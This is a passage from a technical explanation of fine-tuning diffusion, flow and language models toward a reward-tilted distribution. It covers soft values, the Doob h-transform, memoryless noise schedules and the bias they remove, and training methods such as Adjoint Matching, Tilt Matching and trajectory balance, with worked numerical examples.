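| 1 | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.92 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Halfway through the process, the control still pushes a sample at −1 toward the passing side. By t = 0.9, moving that sample across the boundary would take too large a push, so the control there almost vanishes. A sample at 1 is almost certain to pass with or without the control, so late in the process the control is strong only near the boundary. The control raises the pass rate from 50% to 88%, exactly the rate given by the tilting formula.

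This all applies to one given starting noise. In *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle*, Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026) write the ratio of optimal to base path probabilities as exp((r(X₁) − V(X₀, 0))/β) in the notation used here. The term V(X₀, 0) depends on the starting noise and biases the finished samples away from p* unless the noise schedule removes that dependence.

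### The Doob h-transform

Probabilists knew this construction before anyone applied it to generative models. In 1957 Joseph Doob studied how to reweight a random process by a function of its state, and his method now has the name "h-transform". Choose a non-negative weight G for the final state and define

h(x, t) = E_base[ G(X₁) | X_t = x ].

Reweighting every path from a given start in proportion to G(X₁) produces another process with the same noise and an extra drift of σ²∇log h. A control can therefore produce the reweighted paths by changing only the drift, which the derivation of V did not show.

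With G = exp(r/β), log h is V/β, and the extra drift is the optimal control multiplied by σ. If G is instead 1 for samples with some property and 0 for the rest, the transform conditions the base process on that property. If G is a classifier's probability that a finished image shows a cat, the extra drift is the ideal form of classifier guidance, an older way of steering diffusion models towards a label. The transform can also force the process to end at a single point z. If the base process is pure noise with σ = 1, the drift that does this is (z − x)/(1 − t), the remaining distance divided by the remaining time.

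Minimising a cost in control theory and reweighting paths in probability theory therefore give the same drift. Because of this equivalence, the method is also useful when there is no pre-trained model. Physicists and chemists often know the energy E(x) of a molecular configuration x and want samples with density proportional to exp(−E(x)/T), where T is the temperature in suitable units. Domingo-Enrich and Han show that sampling from this density is the same control problem, with a Gaussian as the base distribution and −E(x)/T − log p_base(x) as the reward at β = 1.

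### Tokens as steps

A language model has no drift to adjust, but the argument carries over with tokens as the steps. The state s is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the finished text x earns the reward. The KL between two models' distributions over whole texts is again the expected sum of the KLs at each step. The value of a partial text, often called its soft value, is

V(s) = β log E_base[ exp(r(x)/β) | the text begins with s ].

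It can be computed backwards from the end. A finished text has V = r, and for a partial text

V(s) = β log Σ_a p_base(a | s) exp(V(sa)/β),

where sa is the text s followed by token a. The optimal model reweights each next-token probability by the resulting change in value:

p*(a | s) = p_base(a | s) exp( (V(sa) − V(s))/β ).

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text cancels all the intermediate values and leaves p_base(x) exp((r(x) − V(prompt))/β). Since V(prompt) = β log Z, this is exactly the tilted distribution.

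Suppose a weak model answers "What is 7 × 8?" with two tokens, one for each digit. The first token is 5 with probability 0.4 and 6 with probability 0.6. The second is equally likely to be 6 or 4 after a 5, and equally likely to be 3 or 4 after a 6. The answer 56 has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. Take β = 0.5, so that exp(1/β) ≈ 7.39.

If the model writes 5 first, the average exponentiated reward is 0.5 · 7.39 + 0.5 · 1 = 4.19, and V = 0.5 · log 4.19 = 0.72. If it writes 6 first, every answer is wrong, so the average is 1 and V = 0. At the start, Z = 0.4 · 4.19 + 0.6 · 1 = 2.28. The optimal model therefore writes 5 first with probability 0.4 · 4.19/2.28 = 0.74, and then writes 6 with probability 0.5 · 7.39/4.19 = 0.88.

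| Answer | Reward | Base model | Tilted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 54 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 63 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Multiplying the probabilities from the two steps gives the correct answer a probability of 0.74 · 0.88 = 0.65, the same as tilting the four complete answers directly. The first digit has no reward of its own, but its probability nearly doubles because of what can follow it.

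Using the expected reward in place of the soft value would be a mistake. The base model is right half the time after a first 5, so the expected reward is 0.5, and reweighting by exp(0.5/β) would raise the probability of a first 5 only to 0.64. The correct answer would then come up 57% of the time instead of 65%. The expected reward is calculated as if the base model will choose the second digit, but the improved model will choose it.

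The arithmetic is easy here because there are only four possible answers. For texts of ordinary length, practical methods either estimate the soft value or train a model without computing it.

### Why the prompt causes no bias

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues say that language models avoid the starting-noise problem because they don't build a sample iteratively from an initial noise variable. This is slightly imprecise, since language models also generate in steps. The important difference is that the user supplies the prompt. For a given prompt, V(prompt) is a constant that normalises the distribution over answers, and nobody expects fine-tuning to change how often people ask each question. Every random choice comes after the prompt, and fine-tuning can change all of them.

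A diffusion model starts from randomly drawn noise, and ordinary fine-tuning does not change the distribution of that noise. The arithmetic example would have the same limitation if the first digit came from a fixed random source. Training could still raise the chance of a 6 after a 5 to 88%, but the model would begin with a 5 only 40% of the time, so it would give the correct answer 35% of the time instead of 65%.

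### Existence and convergence

Han and colleagues prove that an algorithm will find the optimal control for a diffusion model with a finite number of steps, which the formulas so far don't guarantee. In their version, the control replaces the base model's score in the mean of each Gaussian step, and the variance stays the same. They assume that the reward is known and that both the reward and the base model's score are smooth, with gradients that change at a limited rate. A pass-or-fail check is not smooth in this sense. The reward can have more than one peak.

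Under these assumptions, they show that if β is large enough at every step, the optimal control is unique, and both it and the value function are smooth. A large β matters because the value function may have several peaks. For example, halfway between two equally good clusters of images, pushing toward either one could be optimal. Subtracting the quadratic penalty leaves an objective with a single peak when β exceeds the step's noise variance times a bound on the curvature of the next value function.

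Han and colleagues' algorithm starts at the last step and works back towards the noise. At each step, the best control depends on the gradient of the value at the next state, and the next state depends on the control, so the algorithm starts with the base model's score and substitutes repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − λ, apart from error inherited from later steps, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far β exceeds its minimum. At λ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce this part of the error at least a thousandfold. They believe this was the first convergence guarantee for fine-tuning diffusion models.

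The theorem can require a very large β. In the proof, each step back towards the noise multiplies the curvature bound by at least 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, fifty steps multiply it by more than 10¹⁵. A λ closer to 1 slows this growth but requires a larger β for any given curvature. These are worst-case bounds, so training may work well at a much smaller β, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. β may also differ between steps, and the total penalty is β times the path KL only if β is the same at every step.

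The guarantee applies to exact functions updated at every possible state, but practitioners train neural networks on samples. Han and colleagues outline an argument that policy gradients reach the optimum for controls that are linear combinations of fixed features. They conjecture a similar rate for this case and leave the case of general neural networks open.

Even the best control in this finite-step problem may not produce the tilted distribution. Tilting a Gaussian step by exp(V/β) usually gives a non-Gaussian distribution, which a control that only shifts the mean cannot reproduce. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, if the sampler takes only one step, the best shift is about 0.65 and gives a pass rate of 74%, compared with 88% under the tilted distribution. More steps reduce the gap, because a smooth value function is nearly linear over a short enough step, and when V is linear the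 tilt only shifts the Gaussian's mean.

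## Why the noise schedule decides whether training reaches the target

Even the ideal controlled process, which a sampler approaches as its steps get smaller, can fail to produce the tilted distribution. The process improves what happens after each starting noise but does not change how often each starting noise occurs. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the initial value function bias.

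Suppose a base model has two equally likely starts. From start A it produces a good output 90% of the time, and from start B 10% of the time, so half of all outputs are good. Let exp(r/β) be 4 for a good output and 1 for a bad one. Tilting the finished outputs directly gives good ones a probability of

0.5 · 4 / (0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 1) = 0.80.

Fine-tuning with a path penalty applies the same weights separately within each start. From A, the chance of a good output rises to 3.6/(3.6 + 0.1) = 0.97. From B, it rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) = 0.31. The starts are still equally likely, so the overall chance is only 0.64. Longer training or a bigger network would not raise it, because 0.64 is the optimum of the penalised problem when the starts are fixed.

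The size of the error depends on how well the starting noise predicts the final output. In every row below, half of the base model's outputs are good, and 80% would be good under the exact tilt.

| Good outputs from A | Good outputs from B | Good outputs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 30% | 77% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 52% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

In general, as before, the optimal control multiplies each path's base probability by exp((r(X₁) − V(X₀, 0))/β). Averaging over the starts that could have led to x gives the distribution of finished samples:

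p(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) · E_base[ exp(−V(X₀, 0)/β) | X₁ = x ].

Without the last factor, this would be the tilted distribution up to a constant. The factor is small for outputs that usually come from promising starts, which are often the high-reward outputs. In the example, it is 0.32 for good outputs and 0.72 for bad ones, which reduces the advantage of a good output from fourfold to 1.8-fold.

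If no noise is added during sampling, the starting point X₀ determines the final sample X₁, so V(X₀, 0) = r(X₁). The two exponentials then cancel, and penalised fine-tuning leaves the base model unchanged. This case matters because flow models, and diffusion models that use the popular DDIM sampler, commonly generate samples this way.

### The bias in a Gaussian model

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out the bias exactly for a Gaussian base model and a reward of −‖x − a‖², which is highest at a target point a. In one dimension, let the base have variance s², let ψ be the squared correlation between starting noise and finished sample, and let k = 2s²(1 − ψ)/β. The optimal control then moves the mean a fraction k/(1 + k) of the way to a and leaves a variance of

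s² · (1 + k(1 − ψ)) / (1 + k)².

At ψ = 0 these are the mean and variance of the exact tilt. At any larger ψ, the mean moves too little and the variance stays too high.

If the base is a standard Gaussian, a = 2, β = 1 and the noise level σ is constant, then the usual straight-line mixing of noise and data gives ψ = exp(−πσ²/2).

| Noise level σ | ψ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
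| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| exact tilt | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that no practical schedule with ψ above zero can recover the tilt. This is correct for exact recovery, but in this example the result matches the tilt to two decimal places once σ reaches 2. The example is an easy case, though, because in a direction where the data have ten times the standard deviation, ψ is still 0.53 at σ = 2. The starting noise therefore matters longest for the features that vary most.

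Lowering β does not correct both the mean and the variance. At σ = 0.5, a β of 0.32 restores the correct mean of 1.33, but the variance falls to 0.18, a little over half the correct value.

### Learning where to start

One remedy is to let fine-tuning change the starting noise as well. Uehara and colleagues proposed this, and Tang gave it a rigorous treatment. If ν is the new starting distribution and p_noise the old one, the objective becomes

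E[ r(X₁) − β ∫₀¹ ½‖u‖² dt ] − β KL(ν ‖ p_noise).

The problem splits in two. First find the best control from every possible start, which gives V(X₀, 0). What remains is to choose ν so as to maximise the average of V minus β times a KL divergence, and that is the original fine-tuning objective with V as the reward. Its solution is again a tilt:

ν*(x) = p_noise(x) exp(V(x, 0)/β) / Z.

The normalizing constant is the same Z as before, because the average of exp(V/β) over the starts equals the base model's average of exp(r/β). Multiplying ν* by the distribution of optimal paths from each start cancels V, so the finished samples follow p*.

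In the two-start example, the average weights are 3.7 from A and 1.3 from B. The best starting distribution therefore puts probability 3.7/(3.7 + 1.3) = 0.74 on A, which gives 0.74 · 0.973 + 0.26 · 0.308 = 0.80.

This remedy works with any noise schedule, even with a deterministic sampler, where all the tilting has to happen in the starting noise. But sampling from ν* is a new generative problem with as many dimensions as the original. Uehara and colleagues had to estimate a value function and train a second model to generate the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this only moves the work elsewhere.

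### The memoryless schedule

Their own remedy is to add enough noise during generation that the final sample X₁ is independent of the starting point X₀ under the base model. They call such a process memoryless. Every starting point then has the same value, V(X₀, 0) = β log Z, so the biasing factor is constant. This remedy, which needs no second model, is the first row of the two-start table.

Flow and diffusion models learn from mixtures of the form α_t · data + γ_t · noise, where α_t rises from 0 to 1 and γ_t falls from 1 to 0. The memoryless schedule is

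σ(t)² = 2γ_t ( γ_t α_t′/α_t − γ_t′ ),

where a prime means a derivative in time. For the common choice α_t = t and γ_t = 1 − t, it simplifies to

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

The noise level σ falls from about 14 at t = 0.01 to 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.14 at t = 0.99, so the noise heavily randomizes early states and barely disturbs nearly finished ones.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove exactly which schedules are memoryless. A schedule can add more noise than the formula prescribes, or somewhat less, and still be memoryless. Their condition is equivalent to requiring that the integral of σ² just after t = 0, which is the total variance injected there, be infinite. If the noise level is finite throughout, the final sample always depends to some extent on the starting point, as in the Gaussian table.

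The main theorem is stricter. It states that only the schedule given by the formula above allows fine-tuning with one noise level and sampling with any other. This matters because people usually want to sample from the fine-tuned model without noise, which takes fewer steps.

An observation in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) helps explain why. With this schedule, generation is the exact time reversal of the process that gradually turns data into noise, matching it over whole paths as well as at each moment. Reweighting the finished samples by exp(r/β) doesn't change how any particular sample turns into noise, so the half-finished samples of the optimal fine-tuned process are distributed exactly like samples from p* with noise added. An ordinary flow model for p* would be trained on these same noisy samples, so the fine-tuned network also has the right velocity for a noiseless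 sampler. A schedule with extra noise also gives the right finished samples, but only if that noise is kept during sampling, because its half-finished samples don't have this distribution.

DDPM, an older diffusion sampler, follows the memoryless schedule in the limit of small steps. Models that normally sample without noise need a noisy sampler for training. With straight-line mixing, the noisy sampler's drift is 2v(x, t) − x/t, where v is the network's velocity, so training can adjust the same network that the noiseless sampler uses later.

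### The infinite noise at the start

The expression 2(1 − t)/t is infinite at t = 0. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the schedule as numerically unstable there and report that practitioners use other schedules.

The noise is infinite, but the thing to be learned need not be. Under the memoryless schedule, the optimal change to the velocity is

v* − v_base = ((1 − t)/(βt)) ∇V.

As t approaches 0, the current state stops being informative about the final sample, so V becomes flat and its gradient vanishes, which can offset the division by t. For example, with a standard Gaussian base and reward x, the change in velocity is (1 − t) / (β((1 − t)² + t²)), which has the finite value 1/β at t = 0.

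The noise level doesn't have to be infinite. If the Gaussian sampler holds σ at its t = 0.025 value until that time and follows the formula afterwards, the correlation between start and finish is about 0.01, provided the simulation is accurate. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift σ(t) slightly to avoid dividing by zero.

Accurate simulation is the harder part. A base model's noisy and noiseless samplers should have the same output distribution. But when Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested their text-to-image flow model before fine-tuning, the noiseless sampler scored 28.3 on ClipScore, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, and the noisy, memoryless sampler scored 24.2. On a model of human preferences, the scores were 17.9 and 16.2. The gap presumably comes from using a finite number of steps and from a network that has not learned the velocity perfectly. Training therefore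 uses rougher pictures than users will see. The gap narrowed after fine-tuning. At the strongest reward setting, the ClipScores were 31.7 without noise and 30.6 with it.

Beyler and Bach found that the training loss is also numerically unstable because it contains both σ and 1/σ, and one of these goes to infinity at each end of the process. Multiplying the loss at time t by 2t(1 − t) cancels both factors without changing the optimum. The schedule is therefore awkward to use, but the infinity alone is not a good reason to reject it.

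### Making early changes expensive

Beyler and Bach keep the memoryless schedule but question the target. They consider two equally likely clusters centred on a horizontal axis, one narrower than the other, with a reward for being close to the axis. Tilting makes the narrow cluster more likely, however far apart the clusters are. A user who wanted each sample to move a little towards the axis also gets a different mix of clusters.

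Weighted Adjoint Matching multiplies the control cost at time t by a weight w(t). Diffusion and flow models determine coarse features, such as which digit appears, before fine ones, such as its brightness. A large weight early on therefore limits changes to coarse features, while a small weight later allows training to increase the reward by changing details. Beyler and Bach prove that this weighting is equivalent to penalising the KL divergence of partial paths as well as whole paths. For example, if w falls from 1 + w₀ to 1 at time t_s, the objective adds a second penalty, with weight w₀, on the divergence up to t_s.

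The resulting optimum is well defined, and Beyler and Bach prove that it is the only critical point of their loss when the control can be any function. But the control equation was linear because the penalty matched the noise. A varying weight removes that match, so the optimum generally has no formula as simple as the one for p*.

An extreme step in the weight is an exception. If early changes are prohibitively expensive, the model follows the base process until t_s and then does the best it can from wherever it is. Finished samples then follow, exactly,

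p(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) · E_base[ exp(−V(X_{t_s}, t_s)/β) | X₁ = x ].

This is the initial value function bias again, with the partially denoised sample at t_s in place of the starting noise. The bias is deliberate here because it keeps the coarse features in their original proportions.

In a small experiment with two clusters, ordinary Adjoint Matching with the memoryless schedule followed the theoretical curve for p*, except at high rewards, where the balance between clusters was even worse than the theory predicts. With an early weight of 100,000 up to t = 0.5 or later, the reward rose and the balance did not change. Stopping the heavy weight at t = 0.25 did almost nothing to preserve the balance, because the clusters had not yet separated.

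Beyler and Bach also fine-tuned a model of handwritten digits with a reward for brightness. After ordinary Adjoint Matching, 18.0% of the model's samples were zeros and 3.4% were ones, at an average brightness of 0.176. The weighted version produced 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones at an average brightness of 0.180. They mention a GRPO-based method that also regularises early steps more strongly, but say that this method doesn't characterise the fine-tuned distribution.

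### Dropping the noise altogether

Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, train on the noiseless sampler directly. They add a control u to the velocity, dX_t/dt = v_base + u, and penalise the size of u instead of a KL divergence, so the "no noise, no change" result does not apply. For deterministic paths from a given start, any change would make the KL divergence infinite, but the size of u remains finite.

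Guo and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their method does not produce exactly the tilted distribution p*. It moves each starting noise sample to the best compromise between reward and effort. Suppose the base flow leaves standard Gaussian noise where it is, the reward is −x²/2, β = 1 and the penalty on effort is quadratic. The optimum halves every starting value, which gives a variance of 0.25, while the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.5. The result is the noise distribution carried along by the new flow, but it has no general formula in terms of p_base and r.

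Guo and colleagues speed up training by carrying the gradient of the reward backwards through only the last few steps of each path. On FLUX.2-Klein, an image generator with four billion parameters, the time per update fell from 345 seconds for the full path to 32 seconds for a single step. The preference score used as the reward rose from 0.290 to 0.413, while a measure of variety among pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.505 to 0.448. DRaFT-1, which differentiates the reward directly, reached a higher reward of 0.458 but a lower variety of 0.401.

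Removing the noise seems to affect the reward less than shortening the backward pass does. On SiT, a smaller image model, the noisy and noiseless versions scored 0.319 and 0.316 when the backward pass covered only the last ten steps, and 0.279 and 0.290 when it covered all fifty. Neither comparison measures the distance to p*. Beyler and Bach also point out that leaving the early steps out of the loss does not keep the model's behaviour at those steps unchanged, because the same network is used at every step and training it on the late steps can also affect the early ones.

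### When there is a single target path distribution

Mirafzali and Marinescu write in their survey that steering a diffusion towards a final reward at quadratic cost produces the base model's path distribution tilted by that reward. Taken at face value, this means every method with a KL penalty on paths produces p*, whatever the schedule.

The statement holds when the optimisation ranges over all distributions of paths. The algebra that gave p* for finished outputs then gives P_base exp(r(X₁)/β)/Z for paths, and the finished samples follow p*. But these tilted paths have starting distribution ν*, and a control cannot change where paths begin, so it can reproduce the tilted path distribution only if ν* matches the actual starting distribution. The two match under a memoryless schedule, and also when every path starts from the same point, as in the survey's own result on sampling from a density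 known up to a constant, where the process begins at zero. A typical flow model has random starts and little or no noise, so the general statement doesn't carry over to it.

Even where the statement holds, the schedule affects the paths. Two memoryless schedules have different base path distributions, so their tilted path distributions also differ. Only the distribution of finished samples is the same.

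When the distribution of starting noise is fixed, the optimal controlled process differs from the tilted path distribution only in how often each start occurs. Its divergence from that distribution is exactly KL(p_noise ‖ ν*), which is also an upper bound on the divergence between the finished samples and p*. In the two-start example, the bound is 0.13 and the actual divergence is 0.07. The bound also equals log E[exp(V(X₀, 0)/β)] − E[V(X₀, 0)]/β, where both averages are over the original starting noise. Reasonable estimates of V at the start are therefore enough to check whether a finite schedule is noisy enough, because the bias is small if V/β hardly varies from one start to another.

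## Training methods designed to reach the tilted distribution

A memoryless schedule makes the tilted distribution p* the optimum of a control problem, but it does not solve that problem. The most direct way to train towards p* uses no control theory. It draws samples from the base model, weights each one by exp(r(x)/β), and continues ordinary training on the weighted samples. This would give exactly p* with unlimited samples, but with a realistic number, a handful usually carry nearly all the weight.

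### Effective sample size

The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size. For weights w₁, …, wₙ it is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one sample has all the weight. Suppose the base model's rewards follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s. In a large sample, the effective share is then exp(−s²/β²).

| s/β | KL(p* ‖ p_base) | Effective samples out of 10,000 |
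|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 4.5 | about 1 |

More complex outputs make this worse. If the reward adds up contributions from independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.5β, then 4 features leave an effective share of 37% of the samples and 36 features leave 0.01%. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues rule out an earlier method, stochastic optimal control matching, for this reason. The method regresses a network directly on the optimal control, but it has to weight whole paths, and the variance of those weights grows exponentially with the dimension.

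Smaller tilts are much easier to reach. If a tilt with s/β = 3 is split into ten equal steps, with fresh samples drawn from the updated model at each step, the effective share is exp(−0.09), or 91%, at every step.

### Training on samples kept by rejection

Rejection sampling keeps or discards each sample instead of weighting it. It draws x from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward. The kept samples follow p* exactly. In the earlier three-output example at β = 0.5, rejection sampling keeps every success and 13.5% of the failures, for a total of 39% of all samples. The kept samples are split 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25 among the three outputs, matching the tilted probabilities in that example's table.

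In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) call training on the samples that survive selection GRAFT. It uses ordinary diffusion training and needs only the reward of each finished sample, not the reward's gradient or the sample's probability. Because selection acts on finished samples, the implied penalty is the KL divergence between the distributions of finished samples, and the starting-noise bias does not arise.

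This method keeps only about one sample in a thousand if the base model passes a check 0.1% of the time and β is small. In practice, people therefore generate M samples and keep the best K, which changes the target distribution. Keeping only the best of M samples reweights the base density by F(r(x))^(M−1), where F(r(x)) is the share of base outputs with a lower reward. An output at the 99th percentile of reward gains a factor of about 2 over a median output when M = 2, and about 470 when M = 10, regardless of the gap between their rewards. The result is a tilted distribution for the reward log F(r), not for r.

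Anil and colleagues also propose P-GRAFT, which trains only the early, noisy steps on partly noised versions of the kept samples and uses the base model for the remaining steps. The network for the early steps is easier to learn, but partly noised samples are less informative about the reward. In their molecule model, where the reward is 1 for a stable molecule, the variance of the reward given the current state was 0.134 at pure noise, still 0.131 halfway through denoising, and 0.085 three quarters of the way through. Even with exact rejection, the final distribution is a softened version of the tilted distribution, because the base model runs the last steps without using the reward.

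### Raising the tilt in small steps

Tilt Matching, which Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025) introduced in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, works on the velocity of a flow model. With straight-line mixing, X_t = tX₁ + (1 − t)X₀, and the velocity at a point x is the average of the direction D = X₁ − X₀ over all pairs of noise and data whose line passes through x at time t. Let p_a be the base distribution multiplied by exp(a·r) and normalised, so that raising a from 0 to 1/β leads from the base model to p*. The velocity then changes at the rate

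∂v_a(x, t)/∂a = Cov_a( D, r(X₁) | X_t = x ).

If the lines through x that go right tend to end at points with higher reward, the covariance is positive in that direction and the velocity turns right.

Suppose a point has two equally likely continuations, one with direction +1 and reward 1, the other with direction −1 and reward 0. The base velocity is 0, and the covariance between direction and reward is 0.5. At β = 0.25, the exact tilted velocity is 0.96. A single step of size 4 gives a velocity of 4 · 0.5 = 2, which is faster than either continuation. If the covariance is recomputed at each step, four steps of size 1 give 1.00 and ten steps give 0.98.

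Each step of the algorithm generates samples with the current model, scores them, mixes them with fresh noise and regresses the next velocity on

v_a(X_t, t) + h · r(X₁) · ( D − v_a(X_t, t) ),

where h is the step size. Nobody has to differentiate the reward, so a pass-or-fail check will do. The average of this target over lines through the same point is the current velocity plus h times the covariance.

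An implicit version removes the error from finite steps. It replaces h·r with e^(hr) − 1 and, inside the bracket, replaces the old velocity with the new one the network is learning. In the example, this gives 0.96 in one step. Errors from imperfect regression remain and can accumulate over successive steps. Potaptchik and colleagues also prove that, for small enough h, the gradient estimates of the implicit version are no noisier than those of weighted training, which has the same optimum. This is because most of the target is the known current velocity, and only a small correction is random.

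Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025) derived nearly the same method in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, using the score instead of the velocity, and they describe the two as essentially the same. Both methods require training a sequence of models, each of which needs new samples.

*Discrete Tilt Matching* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to masked-diffusion language models, which start with every token hidden and reveal the tokens in any order. The same text can therefore arise in exponentially many ways, so its total probability is infeasible to compute, but the network does provide a distribution over the hidden token at each position. Discrete Tilt Matching samples complete texts, hides some of their tokens, and trains the network to predict the hidden tokens with a cross-entropy loss weighted by exp(h·r). The minimiser is the exact tilted distribution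 for each hidden token. The amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, divided by the average weight, is an upper bound on KL(p_{a+h} ‖ p), the divergence of the trained model p from the next target.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters. They report strong gains on Sudoku and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, and competitive results on two sets of mathematics problems. Higher accuracy means that the model earns more reward, but it doesn't measure whether the model's correct answers occur in the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model.

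### Adjoint Matching

When the reward is differentiable, its gradient gives the direction to change each sample, and training can target the fully tilted distribution from the start. Each round of Adjoint Matching has three stages.

1. Sample complete paths from the current model with the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward at each finished sample and carry it back along the path. The carried gradient ã_t starts from ã₁ = ∇r(X₁) and obeys dã_t/dt = −(∇b)ᵀã_t, where b is the base drift and ∇b is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the state.
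3. Adjust the network so that its control u(X_t, t) is closer to σ(t)ã_t/β, by minimising the squared difference along the path. The paths and targets count as fixed data in this stage.

The target follows the formula for the optimal control, u* = (σ/β)∇V, but replaces the gradient of the value function with an estimate from a single path. Least-squares regression averages out the randomness between paths. If the sample moves by noise alone, with σ = 1, and the reward is its final position, the carried gradient is 1 on every path and each target equals the optimal control, 1/β. A pass-or-fail reward has zero gradient almost everywhere, so every target would be zero and the model would never change.

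The full gradient of the objective along a path contains more terms, because moving X_t also changes the controls that the model applies later and what they cost. Call this full gradient a_t. It obeys

da_t/dt = −(∇b)ᵀa_t − (∇u)ᵀ( σa_t − βu ).

At the optimum, the average of σa_t over all paths through a given state is βu. The last bracket therefore averages to zero, and so does the whole last term, because ∇u depends only on the state. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop this term and call what is left the "lean" adjoint. Dropping it avoids differentiating the control and removes a source of noise.

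Away from the optimum, the lean adjoint is no longer the gradient of the objective, so training does not follow steepest ascent. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues nevertheless prove that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected loss. The proof treats the control as an arbitrary function, so it does not guarantee that a finite network will reach it.

The backward stage requires a lot of computation because every step needs derivatives of the base network. Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* that, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sampling the paths took 16.7 seconds per round and carrying the gradients back took 34.7 seconds, with a peak memory of 73.6 GB.

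### Cheaper variants

Shin and colleagues shorten the backward stage by changing the reference process. They replace the base drift with a multiple of x, so the carried gradient equals the final gradient times a known number. To keep the same target, they add a correction to the reward for the difference between the base model and the new reference distribution, a Gaussian. Instead of simulating paths, they produce a finished picture with a noiseless sampler in ten steps, then add fresh noise to it to get the half-finished states. The backward stage then takes 0.4 seconds instead of 34.7.

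The exact version has the same optimal paths as Adjoint Matching, but the practical version departs from it. Adding noise to finished images reproduces the controlled process only at the optimum, and Shin and colleagues say that convergence is not guaranteed. The correction requires the gradient of the base model's log-density at finished images. They estimate this gradient from noisier states, but this introduces some bias. For numerical stability, they also multiply the reward term by (1 − t)^0.9 / t^1.5. This factor is about 29 at t = 0.1 and 0.15 at t = 0.9, so no single β describes the resulting target.

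Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, dispense with reward gradients too. They split the gradient of the value function into a part from the final reward and a part from future control costs. An identity from policy-gradient methods turns the first part into an average of the reward multiplied by a computable direction. They drop the second part, because every estimate of it was either too noisy or too expensive for image models. The network then learns to match

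v_base(X_t, t) + (r(X₁)/β) · ( D − v(X_t, t) ),

where v is the current model's velocity and the samples come from the current model. Each finished picture supplies several training examples with different added noise.

This target is close to that of Tilt Matching, but takes one large step from the base model instead of many small ones. Bergmeister and colleagues show that the exact change in velocity is the covariance averaged over all tilts between the base model and p*, whereas their method uses only the covariance at p*. The two quantities are equal for a Gaussian base with a linear reward, and approximately equal for weak tilts. In the example with two continuations, treated in isolation, the method settles at a velocity of 0.41 instead of 0.46 at β = 1, and at 0.78 instead of 0.96 at β = 0.25. The optimum of Reinforce Adjoint Matching is therefore near p* when the tilt is weak, but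 is not in general exactly p*.

### Trajectory balance for language models

Ordinary language models, which write from left to right, can compute the probability of any text, so they allow a more direct approach. Taking logarithms in the formula for p* gives a condition that must hold for every text:

log Z + log p(x) − log p_base(x) − r(x)/β = 0.

Trajectory balance minimises the square of the left side. The idea comes from generative flow networks, which researchers designed to sample objects in proportion to a reward. The general equation also includes the probability of retracing the steps backwards, but this factor is 1 for text because only one sequence of steps leads to each text. FlowRL, a 2025 method for reasoning models, uses this kind of loss and learns log Z for each prompt with an extra network.

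In the three-output example at β = 0.5, log Z is 1.07. Before training, p equals p_base, so the left side is 1.07 for the failure and 1.07 − 2 = −0.93 for each success. Training makes the failure less probable and the successes more probable until all three values are zero. If the loss is zero for every text, the model is exactly p*. The texts need not come from the current model, so a laboratory can reuse old samples if together they cover everything the model might write.

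When the texts are sampled from the current model p, the expected gradient of half of trajectory balance's squared loss, with the samples held fixed, equals the gradient of KL(p ‖ p*), where p* is the tilted distribution. Descending this gradient gives the same update as exactly optimising the usual penalised objective, apart from a factor of β. Trajectory balance therefore has the same goal as KL-regularised reward maximisation, although people often present matching a distribution as an alternative to maximising a reward.

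Some variants change the target. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to image models. It generates 27 images per prompt and compares each path's share of the group's total probability with its share of the group's total exponentiated reward. Normalising within the group removes Z. But *TMPO*'s target has no factor for the base model, so it is not p*. In the three-output example, this target would be 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47 instead of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25, and the two successes would lose their original two-to-one ratio.

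On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, Li and colleagues report 9.1% more diversity on average than competing methods. They explain this by showing that their loss is related to a forward KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the model drops a mode. But their calculation covers only the paths in the group, so a mode missing from the group's 27 pictures adds nothing to the loss.

### Noise in the training signal

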